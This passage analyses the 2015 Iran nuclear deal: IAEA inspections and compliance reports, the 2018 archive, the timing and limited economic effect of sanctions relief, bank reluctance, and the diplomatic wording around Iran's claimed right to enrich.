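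It was still a large improvement on what came before. In February 2012 the IAEA asked to see a building at Parchin, a military complex where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a bomb. Its director general and its head of safeguards visited the building on 20 September 2015, more than three and a half years later. Satellite images taken in between showed Iran shrouding the building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there.

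### Military sites and secrets

Annex I did not exempt military bases such as Parchin from inspection, despite complaints that they were off limits. Paragraph 74 allowed inspectors to request access only to resolve concerns about Iran's nuclear commitments, not to interfere with its military activities. They could therefore ask to enter a base for a specific reason, but not just to see what was there.

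Iran and the IAEA could negotiate what inspectors did inside a site. At Parchin they agreed on visual inspection and environmental samples. The IAEA reported that it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had tracked them afterwards, but it did not state who collected them. Iran claimed that the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left. Satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder, possibly a chamber for explosive tests, had been there in 2000, though it was gone by 2015.

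The deal also required the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect Iran's commercial, technological and industrial secrets. Iran agreed to raise the number of inspectors cleared to work there to between 130 and 150. It would generally accept people only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. The IAEA had to show Iran the grounds for each request, which could reveal how much foreign intelligence agencies knew. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had got hold of confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

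### The record from January 2016 to May 2018

The IAEA published its findings in quarterly reports, starting with *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* on 26 February 2016. The table compares that report with the ones from November 2016 and 24 May 2018, just after the American withdrawal.

| | Limit | February 2016 | November 2016 | May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 centrifuges installed at Natanz | 5,060 | 5,060 | no more than 5,060 | no more than 5,060 |
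| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | not exceeded | not exceeded | not exceeded |
| Uranium in the enriched stock | 202.8 kg | not exceeded | not exceeded | 123.9 kg |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | 130.9, then below 130 | 130.1 | 120.3 |
| IR-1 centrifuges kept at Fordow | 1,044 | 1,044 | 1,044 | 1,044, including 18 in storage |

Inspectors found no nuclear material at Fordow in any of these periods and got daily access to Natanz whenever they asked. In the autumn of 2016, they recorded Iran taking 48 spare IR-1s out of storage to replace broken ones.

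By mid-2018, the United Nations Secretary-General had counted 11 IAEA reports that Iran was implementing its commitments. But the IAEA itself only listed what its inspectors had found and left governments to judge whether that amounted to compliance.

Some of the counting rules were obscure. The two 2016 reports in the table gave no figure for the enriched uranium stock. Early that year, 20 to 40 kilograms, or 10% to 20% of the permitted amount, was in the pipes of a powder plant at Esfahan. Iran and the IAEA were still discussing the exact quantity in November. The Joint Commission had made decisions about such questions in January 2016, but IAEA member states outside the commission did not see them until that December, so outsiders had to take the stock figure on trust for most of the first year.

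In these reports, Iran exceeded only the limit on heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms are heavier than usual. Reactors of the original Arak type use it to slow neutrons, which lets them run on natural uranium. For 15 years, Iran could keep only the heavy water it needed and had to offer the rest for export. The parties estimated that need at 130 tonnes, falling to 90 once the rebuilt Arak reactor was working. Iran's plant could make about 20 tonnes a year, so Iran had to export regularly to stay near the limit.

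On 17 February 2016 inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes of heavy water in Iran, more than the deal allowed. They had already sealed 20 tonnes for export, which left Iran a week later. An American official quoted by SBS said that Iran had hidden nothing and that inspectors had noticed the excess at once. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, objected in *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016) that the IAEA had reported the shipment before verifying how much had gone abroad. The objection is weak because inspectors had measured and sealed the shipment before it left.

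The excess that autumn was smaller but harder to excuse. Inspectors measured exactly 130.0 tonnes of heavy water on 25 October, and on 2 November the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, raised his concern with the head of Iran's atomic agency. Iran kept producing, and by 8 November its stock had reached 130.1 tonnes. The Institute for Science and International Security saw no justification for this in its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report*, because Iran could have poured the surplus into a river.

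Iran first offered to export 5 tonnes of heavy water, then raised the amount to 11. The German broadcaster DW reported that the shipment left on 19 November and that Iran said it was going to Oman. On 6 December the IAEA verified that it had arrived abroad.

Neither excess brought Iran closer to a bomb, because it had no working heavy-water reactor at Arak. Both show how the parties handled a small breach. Inspectors measured it to a tenth of a tonne, their director general complained, and Iran corrected it within weeks without anyone resorting to sanctions. The later reports in the table do not support critics' reasonable worry that Iran was learning how much it could get away with. By May 2018 Iran was almost 10 tonnes below the heavy-water limit and held only 61% of the enriched uranium it was allowed.

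Iran cooperated less smoothly on undeclared places. The IAEA wrote in May 2018 that its inspectors had visited every location they needed to, but added that "timely and proactive" cooperation from Iran would help. Diplomats quoted in the news report *Iran staying within nuclear deal's restrictions* said one inspection that April had gone "down to the wire", while a senior diplomat said there had been no problem. None of the three IAEA reports mentions any use of the 24-day procedure, so it is hard to know how it would have worked in a dispute.

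In the May 2018 report, the inspectors wrote that they had verified that Iran was not diverting the nuclear material it had declared. Their evaluation of whether Iran had any undeclared material or activities "remained ongoing". They wrote only that verification of the ban on weapons work continued.

Inspectors can count 5,060 centrifuges in a hall, but they cannot prove, however many visits they make, that a large country has hidden nothing. They can only search widely, compare what they find with what the country has declared, and report that they have seen no sign of anything undeclared. Their confidence in that conclusion depends partly on knowing what the country has hidden before.

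### Past weapons work and the archive of 2018

The IAEA had been investigating Iran's past weapons work since 2002, and in 2011 it listed 12 areas of concern. On 14 July 2015, the day of the deal, it agreed with Iran on a schedule for finishing the inquiry. Iran would submit written explanations by 15 August, hold technical meetings with the inspectors and complete everything by 15 October. Paragraph 66 of Annex I obliged Iran to complete these activities but did not make the deal depend on whether the IAEA believed the answers.

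Many of Iran's answers were poor. It denied having had a coordinated weapons programme and refused to discuss some of its modelling of explosions. Iran said it had developed a type of fast detonator after accidents with conventional explosives, but the first five accidents it listed did not fit the dates or the detonator work.

The IAEA nevertheless concluded in December 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work later. The agency found that Iran had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills, and it had no credible sign of any such work after 2009. Its board closed the file on 15 December, a month before most sanctions were lifted.

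Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* objected that on most of the 12 issues the IAEA had merely repeated its evidence from 2011. There was still a practical case for moving on. Iran's leaders had always denied seeking a bomb, and the other parties could have lost the limits on enrichment by insisting on a confession. The drawback of moving on was that inspectors who don't know which people, equipment and materials were involved in a secret programme cannot tell whether any of them are still missing.

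On 30 April 2018, eight days before the United States withdrew from the deal, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented a large archive of Iranian documents on the weapons programme, which Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The next day a spokesperson for the IAEA (2018) restated the agency's 2015 assessment. Much of the archive was about the years before 2004, when the programme was known as the Amad Plan. The archive was not evidence that Iran had exceeded any of the deal's limits on enrichment.

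But the archive gave inspectors a lot to check. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA has all of it, and that it covers roughly 15 major sites besides the four the agency went on to investigate. They also say that Iran began building Fordow under the Amad Plan, specifically to make weapon-grade uranium. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited Varamin, a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district, and an explosives test site called Marivan. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all three.

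In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that these places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had never declared the material involved, and Grossi could not say whether it was still outside the inspectors' control. Iran rejected the findings and blamed the contamination on sabotage.

The IAEA's 2025 conclusions are hard to reconcile with those it reached in 2015. In 2015 it found no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly admitted, yet Varamin had been a pilot plant for converting uranium. It also said the weapons work had gone no further than studies and skills, but according to Albright and colleagues, it now believes that Iran carried out four explosive tests of full-scale implosion systems at Marivan in 2003.

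Turquzabad is the most damaging case for the deal's inspection system. According to the same account, Iran kept equipment or nuclear material from the old programme there from 2009 until 2018, including all the years in which the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept its limits. Those quarterly reports could still be accurate, because they covered what Iran had declared.

The known uranium would have brought Iran negligibly closer to a bomb. The inspectors' questions included about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, while one bomb requires 6 tonnes of natural uranium. The equipment mattered more because it came from a conversion plant, one of the facilities Iran would have needed to supply a secret program. Critics were right that closing the file left gaps in what inspectors knew, but the evidence does not show that Iran used those gaps to enrich uranium secretly while the deal was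 in force.

### What the inspections cost, and whom they covered

The IAEA's extra work in Iran cost little compared with the sanctions. The agency put it at €9.2 million a year, including €3 million for the Additional Protocol. Voluntary contributions from member states paid for all of it in 2016, and by 2018 the agency's regular budget covered €4.1 million. One earlier estimate put Iran's lost oil exports under sanctions at up to $5 billion a month. At that upper figure, Iran lost more every two hours than the IAEA's extra work cost in a year.

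The main burden of inspection for Iran was having to reveal so much about its programme. It had to house inspectors, give them long-term visas and tell them where it made its rotors, a location that would be valuable to anyone planning to sabotage or bomb the programme. The six other countries in the deal contributed money and staff time to the inspections, but the deal gave inspectors no new rights in any of them. Germany already had to accept inspection of all its nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the five nuclear-armed countries let the IAEA into some civilian plants under separate voluntary agreements.

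## Lifting the sanctions, and how much relief arrived

Iran got no new relief for agreeing to the deal in July 2015. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in force for another six months, until inspectors confirmed that Iran had dismantled what it had promised to. In the meantime, it kept only the small amount of sanctions relief from the 2013 interim deal.

### The order of exchange

Annex V of the deal, in the text that The Iran Primer reproduces, ties the two sides' steps to four dates.

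| Milestone | Date | Iran | The other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | Starts dismantling | Issue the legal acts that will lift sanctions, to take effect later |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | Has completed its first steps, which the IAEA confirms | Lift the main sanctions the same day |
| Transition Day | October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA found all Iran's nuclear material to be in peaceful use | Seeks ratification of the Additional Protocol | EU ends most remaining measures; US administration seeks repeal of the suspended laws |
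| Termination Day | October 2025 | No new step | Security Council closes the case; EU ends the rest |

Between October and January, Iran took most of the risk, because it dismantled parts of its nuclear program while the sanctions still applied. If the other side had backed out, Iran could have reinstalled its centrifuges within a few years at most, but it could not have recovered the core of the Arak reactor, which it filled with concrete only in the final days before Implementation Day.

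The negotiators reduced this risk by having the sanctions relief approved in advance. On Adoption Day the EU adopted the regulation ending its sanctions, and President Obama's administration issued the American waivers. Both would take effect once the IAEA had verified Iran's work, so neither Brussels nor Washington had to make a second political decision. Annex V set no date for Implementation Day, which gave Iran some control over the timing, and Iran finished its work in 90 days.

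After 16 January the other parties also faced a risk, because they could restore sanctions but could not take back money Iran had already spent. Iran had to keep its limits for years in exchange for relief that might stop at any time.

For Transition Day, the American administration promised only to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate", and Iran's government promised only to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol. Neither could promise what its legislature would do. Until Transition Day, for up to eight years, the American sanctions statutes would remain law and Iran would apply the protocol only provisionally.

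### Ended, suspended and untouched

The EU went furthest in granting relief. It repealed the rules that had stopped European companies from buying Iranian oil, insuring tankers, moving money to and from Iran and investing in its oil and gas fields. Most Iranian banks could rejoin SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment orders. But the EU only suspended many of the matching provisions in its underlying political decision, and was to end them on Transition Day.

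The Security Council ended its earlier sanctions resolutions, with a procedure for bringing them back. It kept restrictions on conventional arms for five years, on missile technology for eight and on nuclear purchases for ten. Chin and Lincy count 121 people and organisations on the UN blacklist before Implementation Day. The Council removed 36 of them.

Under the deal, the United States would "cease the application" of its nuclear-related secondary sanctions, and it did so without repealing any laws. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016), President Obama revoked four executive orders and part of a fifth, which he could do alone. For sanctions that Congress had written into law, he used waivers, which a president has to keep renewing. The Treasury also took many Iranian banks, companies and officials off its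 sanctions lists.

Primary sanctions, which bind Americans, stayed almost entirely in place. Besides the exceptions for airliners, carpets and food, the Treasury let foreign subsidiaries of American companies trade with Iran, though their American parents still could not. It also kept its powers to punish anyone, American or not, over ballistic missiles, human rights abuses, the wars in Syria and Yemen, and Iranian support for terrorism. *Implementation Day Iran Sanction Relief Arrives*, a note to clients from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the Treasury announced new missile sanctions the day after Implementation Day.

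Iran objected to such measures, but the deal had never covered them. The deal included a long, specific list of sanctions to be lifted, which the United States declared was the complete list of its *nuclear-related* sanctions. The negotiators had kept missiles and regional wars out of the deal, which made it easier to reach an agreement but left a second set of sanctions in place, often aimed at the same people.

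A made-up sale shows how the two kinds of sanctions worked in practice. Suppose that in 2016 a German company wanted to sell a packaging machine to an Iranian dairy. EU law allowed it, and the United States no longer threatened the company for dealing with an ordinary Iranian business. The company could still get into trouble in several ways:

- If the dairy paid in dollars, the payment would normally pass through a bank in New York, which could not legally handle it.
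- If the machine contained enough American parts, the company needed American permission to send it to Iran.
- If the manager approving the sale was an American citizen, he or she was breaking the law.
- If the dairy's hidden owner was on an American blacklist, the secondary sanctions still applied.

Davis Polk's *JCPOA Implementation Day Raises New Sanctions Challenges* (2016), another law firm's note, warned non-American clients about the export rules and the remaining secondary sanctions. A careful company could avoid all of these problems, but it had to pay lawyers and investigators to do so, and it also had to find a bank that would handle the transaction.

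### What reached Iran's economy

In April 2016, three months after Implementation Day, the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, told Bloomberg Television that Iran had got "almost nothing" from the deal. The figures in the table come from the *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018), one of the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of its members' economies. Iran's fiscal year ends on 20 March, so 2016/17 was the first full year of relief. The last column is a projection from March 2018.

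| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports (million barrels a day) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Oil and gas export earnings ($ billion) | 26.9 | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| Economic growth | −1.6% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| Growth outside the oil sector | −3.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment | 11.0% | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| Fixed investment (share of GDP) | 23.3% | 20.9% | 20.9% |

Seif's complaint that Iran had gained almost nothing soon stopped being true of oil. Crude exports rose by half in the first year and returned to their 2011 level of 2.5 million barrels a day in the second. Earnings from oil and gas nearly doubled in the first year.

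The growth rate of 12.5% overstates the recovery, though. Output in the oil sector grew by 61.6% that year and the rest of the economy by 3.3%. For those rates to average 12.5%, oil must have made up about 16% of the economy and contributed nearly 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. The oil growth came mostly from reopening wells that sanctions had forced Iran to shut, which can happen only once, and oil fields employ few people.

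Most Iranians would have noticed much less. Unemployment rose in the first year of relief and investment fell as a share of the economy. Inflation fell from 45% in June 2013 to under 7% in June 2016, but most of that drop came before Implementation Day. The IMF found that incomes were about the same as a decade earlier, and in late 2017 Iranians protested in several cities.

Some of the disappointment came from the fall in oil prices rather than from the deal. According to the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2016 Article IV Consultation* (2017), Iran's oil sold for an average of $79 a barrel in 2014/15 and was expected to fetch $48 in 2016/17. At $48, the extra 0.7 million barrels a day that Iran exported in the first year of relief were worth about $12 billion. At $79, its total exports that year would have earned about $24 billion more than they did, so the price fall cost Iran roughly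 twice what the extra crude brought in. Iranian voters had no easy way to separate the effect of the price fall from that of the deal.

Seif's claims about money and banks were better supported. Iran had trouble bringing home export earnings from some of its customers, and still did two years later. The IMF cites this as one reason Iran's reserves fell by $8.7 billion between March 2017 and early 2018, even though the country was exporting far more than before.

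Foreign investment was also disappointing. It rose rapidly, from about $2 billion in 2015 to $3.4 billion in 2016 and $5 billion in 2017, according to UN trade statistics, but the 2017 figure was still little more than 1% of Iran's GDP. The government was counting on foreign capital to reach its target of 8% growth a year.

### Why the banks held back

By early 2017 Iranian banks had relationships with about 238 foreign banks, half as many as in 2006, according to the IMF. The foreign banks were small and medium-sized. Large international banks, which finance big projects, mostly stayed away.

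Their biggest problem was the dollar. When a bank in Germany pays a bank in South Korea in dollars, the two usually settle through accounts at American banks. This process, called clearing, brings an American bank into a deal between two foreigners. Until 2008, American rules let Iranian payments clear through the United States if they began and ended at foreign banks. Iran wanted this exception back, but the White House replied in 2016, correctly, that the deal did not include it. Because most of the world's oil trade is in dollars, the deal let Iran sell its oil but left it without the usual means of collecting payment.

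The banks also remembered past penalties. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A bank earning $50 million a year from Iranian business would lose money on it, on average, if the yearly chance of a penalty that large were more than about 1 in 180. Banks' lawyers could rarely promise a lower risk, because they could not be sure who owned the Iranian companies involved.

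The negotiators had foreseen part of this. A footnote in Annex II assured foreign banks that they could deal with an unlisted Iranian bank even if it also had blacklisted customers, as long as they stayed out of those customers' transactions. But a foreign bank still had to work out which transactions those were.

A cautious foreign bank might have avoided Iran in 2016 even if the United States had lifted every sanction, partly because Iran's own banks were weak. About 12% of their loans were reported as bad, and the true figure was probably higher. State-owned banks had negative capital on average. Iran was also only beginning to meet international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In June 2016 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets those standards, suspended its countermeasures for a year to see whether Iran would carry out its reforms.

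Finally, the relief might not last. Arnold & Porter told its clients in January 2016 that a new president could undo some of it within a year. This risk is greater for longer commitments. If the chance of sanctions returning were 10% each year, to take an illustrative figure, they would have a less than 2% chance of returning during the two months a trader needs to ship and sell a cargo of oil, but a 65% chance of returning during a bank's ten-year loan. That would help explain why oil sales recovered so quickly while investment did not.

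Iran had the same difficulty buying airliners. Iran Air, the national carrier, ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus, 80 from Boeing and 20 from the smaller manufacturer ATR. Airbus planes contain many American parts, so even the European orders needed licences from the US Treasury, which did not grant them until the autumn of 2016. By the time the United States left the deal in May 2018, Iran had received three Airbuses, eight ATRs and no Boeings. The numbers were low partly because manufacturers have long queues and Boeing had not planned to deliver before 2018. But Iran also struggled to find banks that would finance the purchases, and a footnote in the deal let the United States stop the sales if Iran used the planes for anything but civil aviation.

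American officials tried to help. The Treasury published long explanations of what was now legal and added to them during 2016. In May, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and told them they had nothing to fear from legitimate business with Iran. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, responded in the *Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing any business there. Levey, who had earlier led the Treasury's campaign to persuade banks to leave Iran, objected that the State Department was encouraging foreign banks to do business that the Treasury still forbade to American ones.

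An episode in Oman is more telling, because the Treasury gave specific permission. Iran had the equivalent of $5.7 billion in Omani rials at Bank Muscat and wanted to change it into euros, which was easiest to do through dollars. A Republican-led Senate subcommittee reported in 2018 that the Treasury had issued a licence for this in February 2016 and that officials had encouraged two American banks to carry out the exchange. Both banks refused. The investigators complained that the Obama administration had gone further for Iran than it had told Congress it would, but the banks' refusal matters more to anyone designing a deal.

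The text of the deal reflects the fact that governments can lift sanctions but cannot order private firms to trade. The other parties promised to lift their sanctions, publish clear guidance and avoid policies "specifically intended" to damage normal trade with Iran. If Iran thought a remaining sanction was blocking its relief, it could take the matter to a working group, which had 30 working days to settle it. This procedure had no obvious remedy if a private bank simply did not want Iranian business.

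The six powers could have promised more of what governments control. They could have offered export credits, in which a state guarantees a loan and takes on the risk that deterred banks. The deal committed the EU only to "consider" these. The United States could have restored the old exception for dollar payments. That would have addressed the largest complaint, but it would have given up leverage that Washington wanted in its disputes with Iran over missiles and terrorism, and Congress would have fought it.

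### The charge that relief came too early

Many critics in Washington, Israel and Saudi Arabia had the opposite complaint to Seif's, that Iran had received too much, too soon. Its limits were spread over 10 to 15 years, but it got the most valuable relief on the first day. Iran could then spend the money on its allies in the region, including President Assad's government in Syria, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and the Houthi rebels in Yemen.

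Estimates of how much money sanctions relief gave Iran depend on what is counted. President Trump cited $150 billion. Iran had more than $100 billion in foreign reserves, but Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told Congress in July 2015 that it could use only about half, because it had already pledged much of the rest or lent it to borrowers who were unlikely to repay. In early 2017 the IMF estimated that about $30 billion had been released, equal to about 8% of Iran's GDP. Nearly all of it was Iran's own money, much of it payment for oil already delivered.

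The "cash" in the criticism was a separate payment that the nuclear deal did not require. On 17 January 2016, the day after Implementation Day, the United States sent Iran $400 million in euros, Swiss francs and other currencies. It was the first part of a $1.7 billion settlement of a dispute over weapons that Iran had paid for before its 1979 revolution and never received. American prisoners left Iran the same day, and critics called the money a ransom. The full settlement was small compared with the oil revenue.

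Iran did send money to its allies. Kerry conceded in January 2016 that some of the relief would end up with the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs Iran's operations abroad, or with groups the United States considers terrorists. In 2018 the State Department estimated that Iran had spent more than $16 billion since 2012 on Assad and its other partners in Syria, Iraq and Yemen.

But that estimate weakens the case that relief was the cause. It covers about four years before Implementation Day, when oil sanctions were at their harshest, and averages less than $3 billion a year. Iran evidently thought these wars worth paying for even when it was poor. Its oil and gas earnings then rose by $23 billion in a single year, so it could have paid for more, but that doesn't show that it did.

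Based on the figures in the IMF review, the Iranian central government's oil revenue barely rose in 2016/17 after inflation. Its total spending rose by about 14%, but taxes and borrowing covered most of the increase. This makes it unlikely that much new oil money reached the military through the ordinary budget. It could still have arrived through other channels, because part of Iran's oil income goes to a separate state fund and the Revolutionary Guards own businesses. Money is also interchangeable, so if relief paid for a road, it freed other money that could go to Hezbollah.

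The critics' point about timing is harder to answer than their point about the allies, but it applies only to part of the relief. The $30 billion was a one-time release, and once Iran had it, the other parties could no longer use it to pressure Iran. Iran also gained from higher oil sales, and as long as the other parties could cut those off, it had a strong reason to keep to its limits. These sales were worth more than the released assets. Over the two years in the table, Iran's oil and gas earnings exceeded their 2015/16 level by a total of about $60 billion, twice the value of those assets, though higher prices account for some of this.

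The negotiators could have agreed to release the frozen money in instalments, each after a favourable IAEA report, roughly as the 2013 interim deal had done. Iran would surely have asked for something similar in return, such as removing its centrifuges in stages, and its breakout time would then have taken longer to reach one year. The negotiators chose to get all the main nuclear steps done within months, which meant agreeing to release the money promptly.

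## Presenting the limits as respect for a right to enrich

Iran's leaders could hardly accept limits on enrichment just to sell more oil, because for a decade they had described it as a national right that foreigners wanted to take away. They needed wording that made the limits look like Iran's own choice, but President Obama's administration needed to be able to tell Congress that it had recognised no right to enrich.

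### Two readings of Article IV

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the "research, production and use" of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Iran argues that this includes enriching uranium for reactor fuel. The treaty bans weapons but does not ban centrifuges, and nobody calls the enrichment plants in Germany, Japan and Brazil a breach of it.

Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, took the opposite view in October 2013. She told a Senate committee that Article IV gives nobody a right to enrich because it doesn't mention enrichment.

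The two sides partly meant different things by a right to enrich. Iran has a good case that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid enrichment, but a much weaker one that other countries must accept Iranian enrichment whatever Iran has done. Under the UN Charter, a country's duty to obey the Security Council overrides its rights under other treaties, so the Council's 2006 order to suspend enrichment was binding however one reads Article IV. Iran called the order illegal and ignored it.

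American officials were also thinking about other countries. South Korea was asking for American consent to enrich, and any right Iran had to enrich would have belonged to every member of the treaty.

### From zero enrichment to a "mutually defined" programme

In March 2005, a year before it announced its first enriched uranium, Iran offered France, Germany and the United Kingdom a plan that would have started with 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The three governments wanted Iran to give up enrichment altogether and turned the offer down. Refusing it did not hold Iran to 3,000 centrifuges, and ten years later Iran had about 19,500. Accepting it might not have done so either, because the 3,000 were only meant as a first stage.

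At secret talks in Oman in March 2013, American officials told the Iranians that Obama was willing to explore a limited enrichment programme under strict inspection. This was the most important concession, and it came months before anyone had agreed on how to word it.

A week before the interim deal of November 2013, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, announced that Iran's right to enrich was inalienable and therefore didn't need anyone's recognition. Iran could now sign a text without the recognition it had demanded in Istanbul in 2011.

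Under the interim deal, whose text the Arms Control Association reproduces, a final agreement would involve a "mutually defined enrichment programme". This wording implies that Iran would enrich uranium, but doesn't settle whether it had a right to. Iranian officials could argue that governments wouldn't negotiate the size of a programme that was forbidden, while American officials could reply that Iran wouldn't need six other governments to help define the programme if it were exercising a right. The text also made every term conditional on agreement on all the others, so the concession would lapse if the talks failed.

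The programme also had to be "consistent with practical needs", which postponed the argument over how large those needs were. The Americans could say that Iran currently needed almost no enrichment because Bushehr ran on Russian fuel, while Iran could count all the reactors it hoped to build.

Within hours of the signing, President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the six powers had accepted Iran's right to enrich on its own soil, while US Secretary of State John Kerry said the document recognised no such right. The powers had accepted enrichment in practice, but the legal wording did not recognise a right to it.

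### What the phrases of 2015 conceded

The preface to the final deal, as published on The Iran Primer, states each side's hopes in a separate paragraph. Iran "envisions" its enrichment growing at a reasonable pace into a commercial industry, while the E3/EU+3 "envision" becoming confident that Iran's programme is peaceful. Each side could quote its own paragraph at home without having to endorse the other's.

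The table lists the phrases most useful to Tehran.

| Wording | What Iran's leaders could claim | What it conceded |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary measures" | Nobody had imposed the limits | Mostly form, though Iran took on no new treaty obligation |
| Iran's "own long-term enrichment" plan | Iran was following its own schedule | Form for ten years, then permission to grow |
| Clause iv: same treatment as any other non-nuclear-weapon state | Iran's special status would end | Substance, but only at the end |
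| Clause xi: no precedent | Iran had given away nobody else's rights | Form for Iran, whose own limits stayed the same |
| "Sovereign rights of Iran" | Inspectors had to respect Iran's sovereignty | Form, since the 24-day procedure still applied |

The 2013 and 2015 documents describe both the nuclear limits and the sanctions relief as "voluntary", including Iran's storage of centrifuges and the EU's purchases of Iranian oil. The 2013 interim deal also words some of the limits as Iran's own decisions. Iran "announces" that it will not enrich above 5%, and "has decided" to turn some of its uranium into oxide. China could announce a cap on its computing power in much the same way.

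None of this loosened any of the limits, and Iran would have faced the same consequences for its 5,061st centrifuge if the limits had been described more sternly. But the word was also legally accurate, because the deal was a political commitment and not a treaty. That made it easier both to conclude and to leave.

Paragraph 1 describes the limits as part of "Iran's long term plan", and paragraph 5 introduces the 15-year limits with "Based on its long-term plan". For the first decade this wording was a polite fiction, since Iran wanted many more centrifuges and the six powers had bargained over the number. After that it described a real plan, because Iran's confidential plan set the pace of expansion and the other parties accepted it.

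Clause iv, which promised Iran the most, said that after successful implementation Iran would "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". An Iranian could stress the words "its right", which imply that the right already existed. An American could reply that the clause doesn't mention enrichment, only nuclear energy, and that Iran had to implement the deal before it could fully enjoy the right. The interim deal had promised Iran equal treatment, which would have meant enriching without special caps, only after the final agreement had run for its "full duration". The 2015 clause left those words out. The deal broke down before Iran could receive equal treatment.

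The no-precedent clause let Iran tell other developing countries that it had not created a new inspection standard for them, and let the United States tell its allies that it had not approved enrichment for everyone. The second message was hard to get across. In a 2009 agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates had promised not to enrich uranium. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in 2015 that the Emirati ambassador had told him his country no longer felt bound by that promise. The embassy replied that its government's position had not changed.

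Paragraph 74 of Annex I required inspectors to request access "with due observance of the sovereign rights of Iran". This wording may have affected the inspectors' tone, but it did not give Iran a veto.

Iran's largest legal gain was the end of the Security Council's ban on enrichment, rather than any of these phrases. The Council had forbidden Iran to enrich any uranium since 2006, and it now endorsed a deal that let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges.

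### One agreement, described twice

On 14 July 2015 Rouhani and Obama each went on television to explain the deal. Rouhani told Iranians that the other side had first wanted them to keep only 100 centrifuges, then 1,000, then 4,000, and that Iran would now keep more than 6,000. Obama told Americans that Iran would remove two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. Both described the same cut, from about 19,500 machines to 6,104. Rouhani's total included the 1,044 at Fordow, which the deal barred from enriching uranium.

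Iran's state news agency, IRNA, went further than Rouhani, reporting that the policy of preventing Iranian enrichment had failed and that Iran would dismantle no centrifuges or nuclear facilities. The claim about dismantling was true only in the narrowest sense, since Iran put most of its centrifuges into storage and disabled the Arak reactor. A week after the deal, Zarif made a different argument to parliament, saying that Israel had never been so isolated, even among its allies.

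Khamenei was more guarded, calling the end of the talks a milestone but writing to Rouhani that the text needed careful scrutiny. In a speech two days later he promised that Iran's policy towards the "arrogant" American government would not change. He argued that after 12 years of struggle the six powers had to put up with thousands of centrifuges turning in Iran. He also denied that the deal had kept Iran from a bomb, saying his own religious ruling had already forbidden one. By that account, Iran gave up very little, since the limits only ruled out something it did not want.

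Opponents in Tehran were not persuaded. Foad Izadi, a professor at the University of Tehran, complained that of Khamenei's 19 red lines for the negotiations, "18 and a half have been crossed." After the outline agreement in April, Hossein Shariatmadari, the editor of the hard-line newspaper *Kayhan*, had compared the exchange to trading a race-ready horse for a broken bridle. Critics objected that Iran alone had accepted limits, while five of the countries it negotiated with kept nuclear weapons. They also argued that Iran was destroying a reactor core while the United States was only suspending its sanctions, and that foreigners might enter Iranian military bases.

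These critics had read the text correctly. The limits applied only to Iran, even if they were called voluntary, and the United States could reimpose suspended sanctions more easily than Iran could restore a reactor core filled with concrete. Their case was weaker on what Iran should have done instead. The inequality between countries with and without nuclear weapons came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran had ratified in 1970, and rejecting the deal would have left both that inequality and the sanctions in place.

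During the argument in parliament, Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's atomic agency, said a member had threatened to kill him and bury him in cement at Arak. On 13 October parliament approved the deal by 161 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions, and the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, agreed the next day.

Khamenei consented to the deal in a letter to Rouhani on 21 October, but set conditions. He wanted written assurances from the United States and the EU that the sanctions would end. Iran was not to send its uranium abroad or alter Arak until the IAEA had closed its file on past weapons work. Any new sanctions, on any pretext, would count as a breach.

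The condition about the file was met, because the IAEA's board closed it on 15 December, before Iran shipped its uranium out on 28 December and poured the concrete in January. The condition about new sanctions failed the day after Implementation Day, when the United States announced missile sanctions, but Iran stayed in the deal. Khamenei's conditions seem to have served mainly as a record he could point to if things went wrong.

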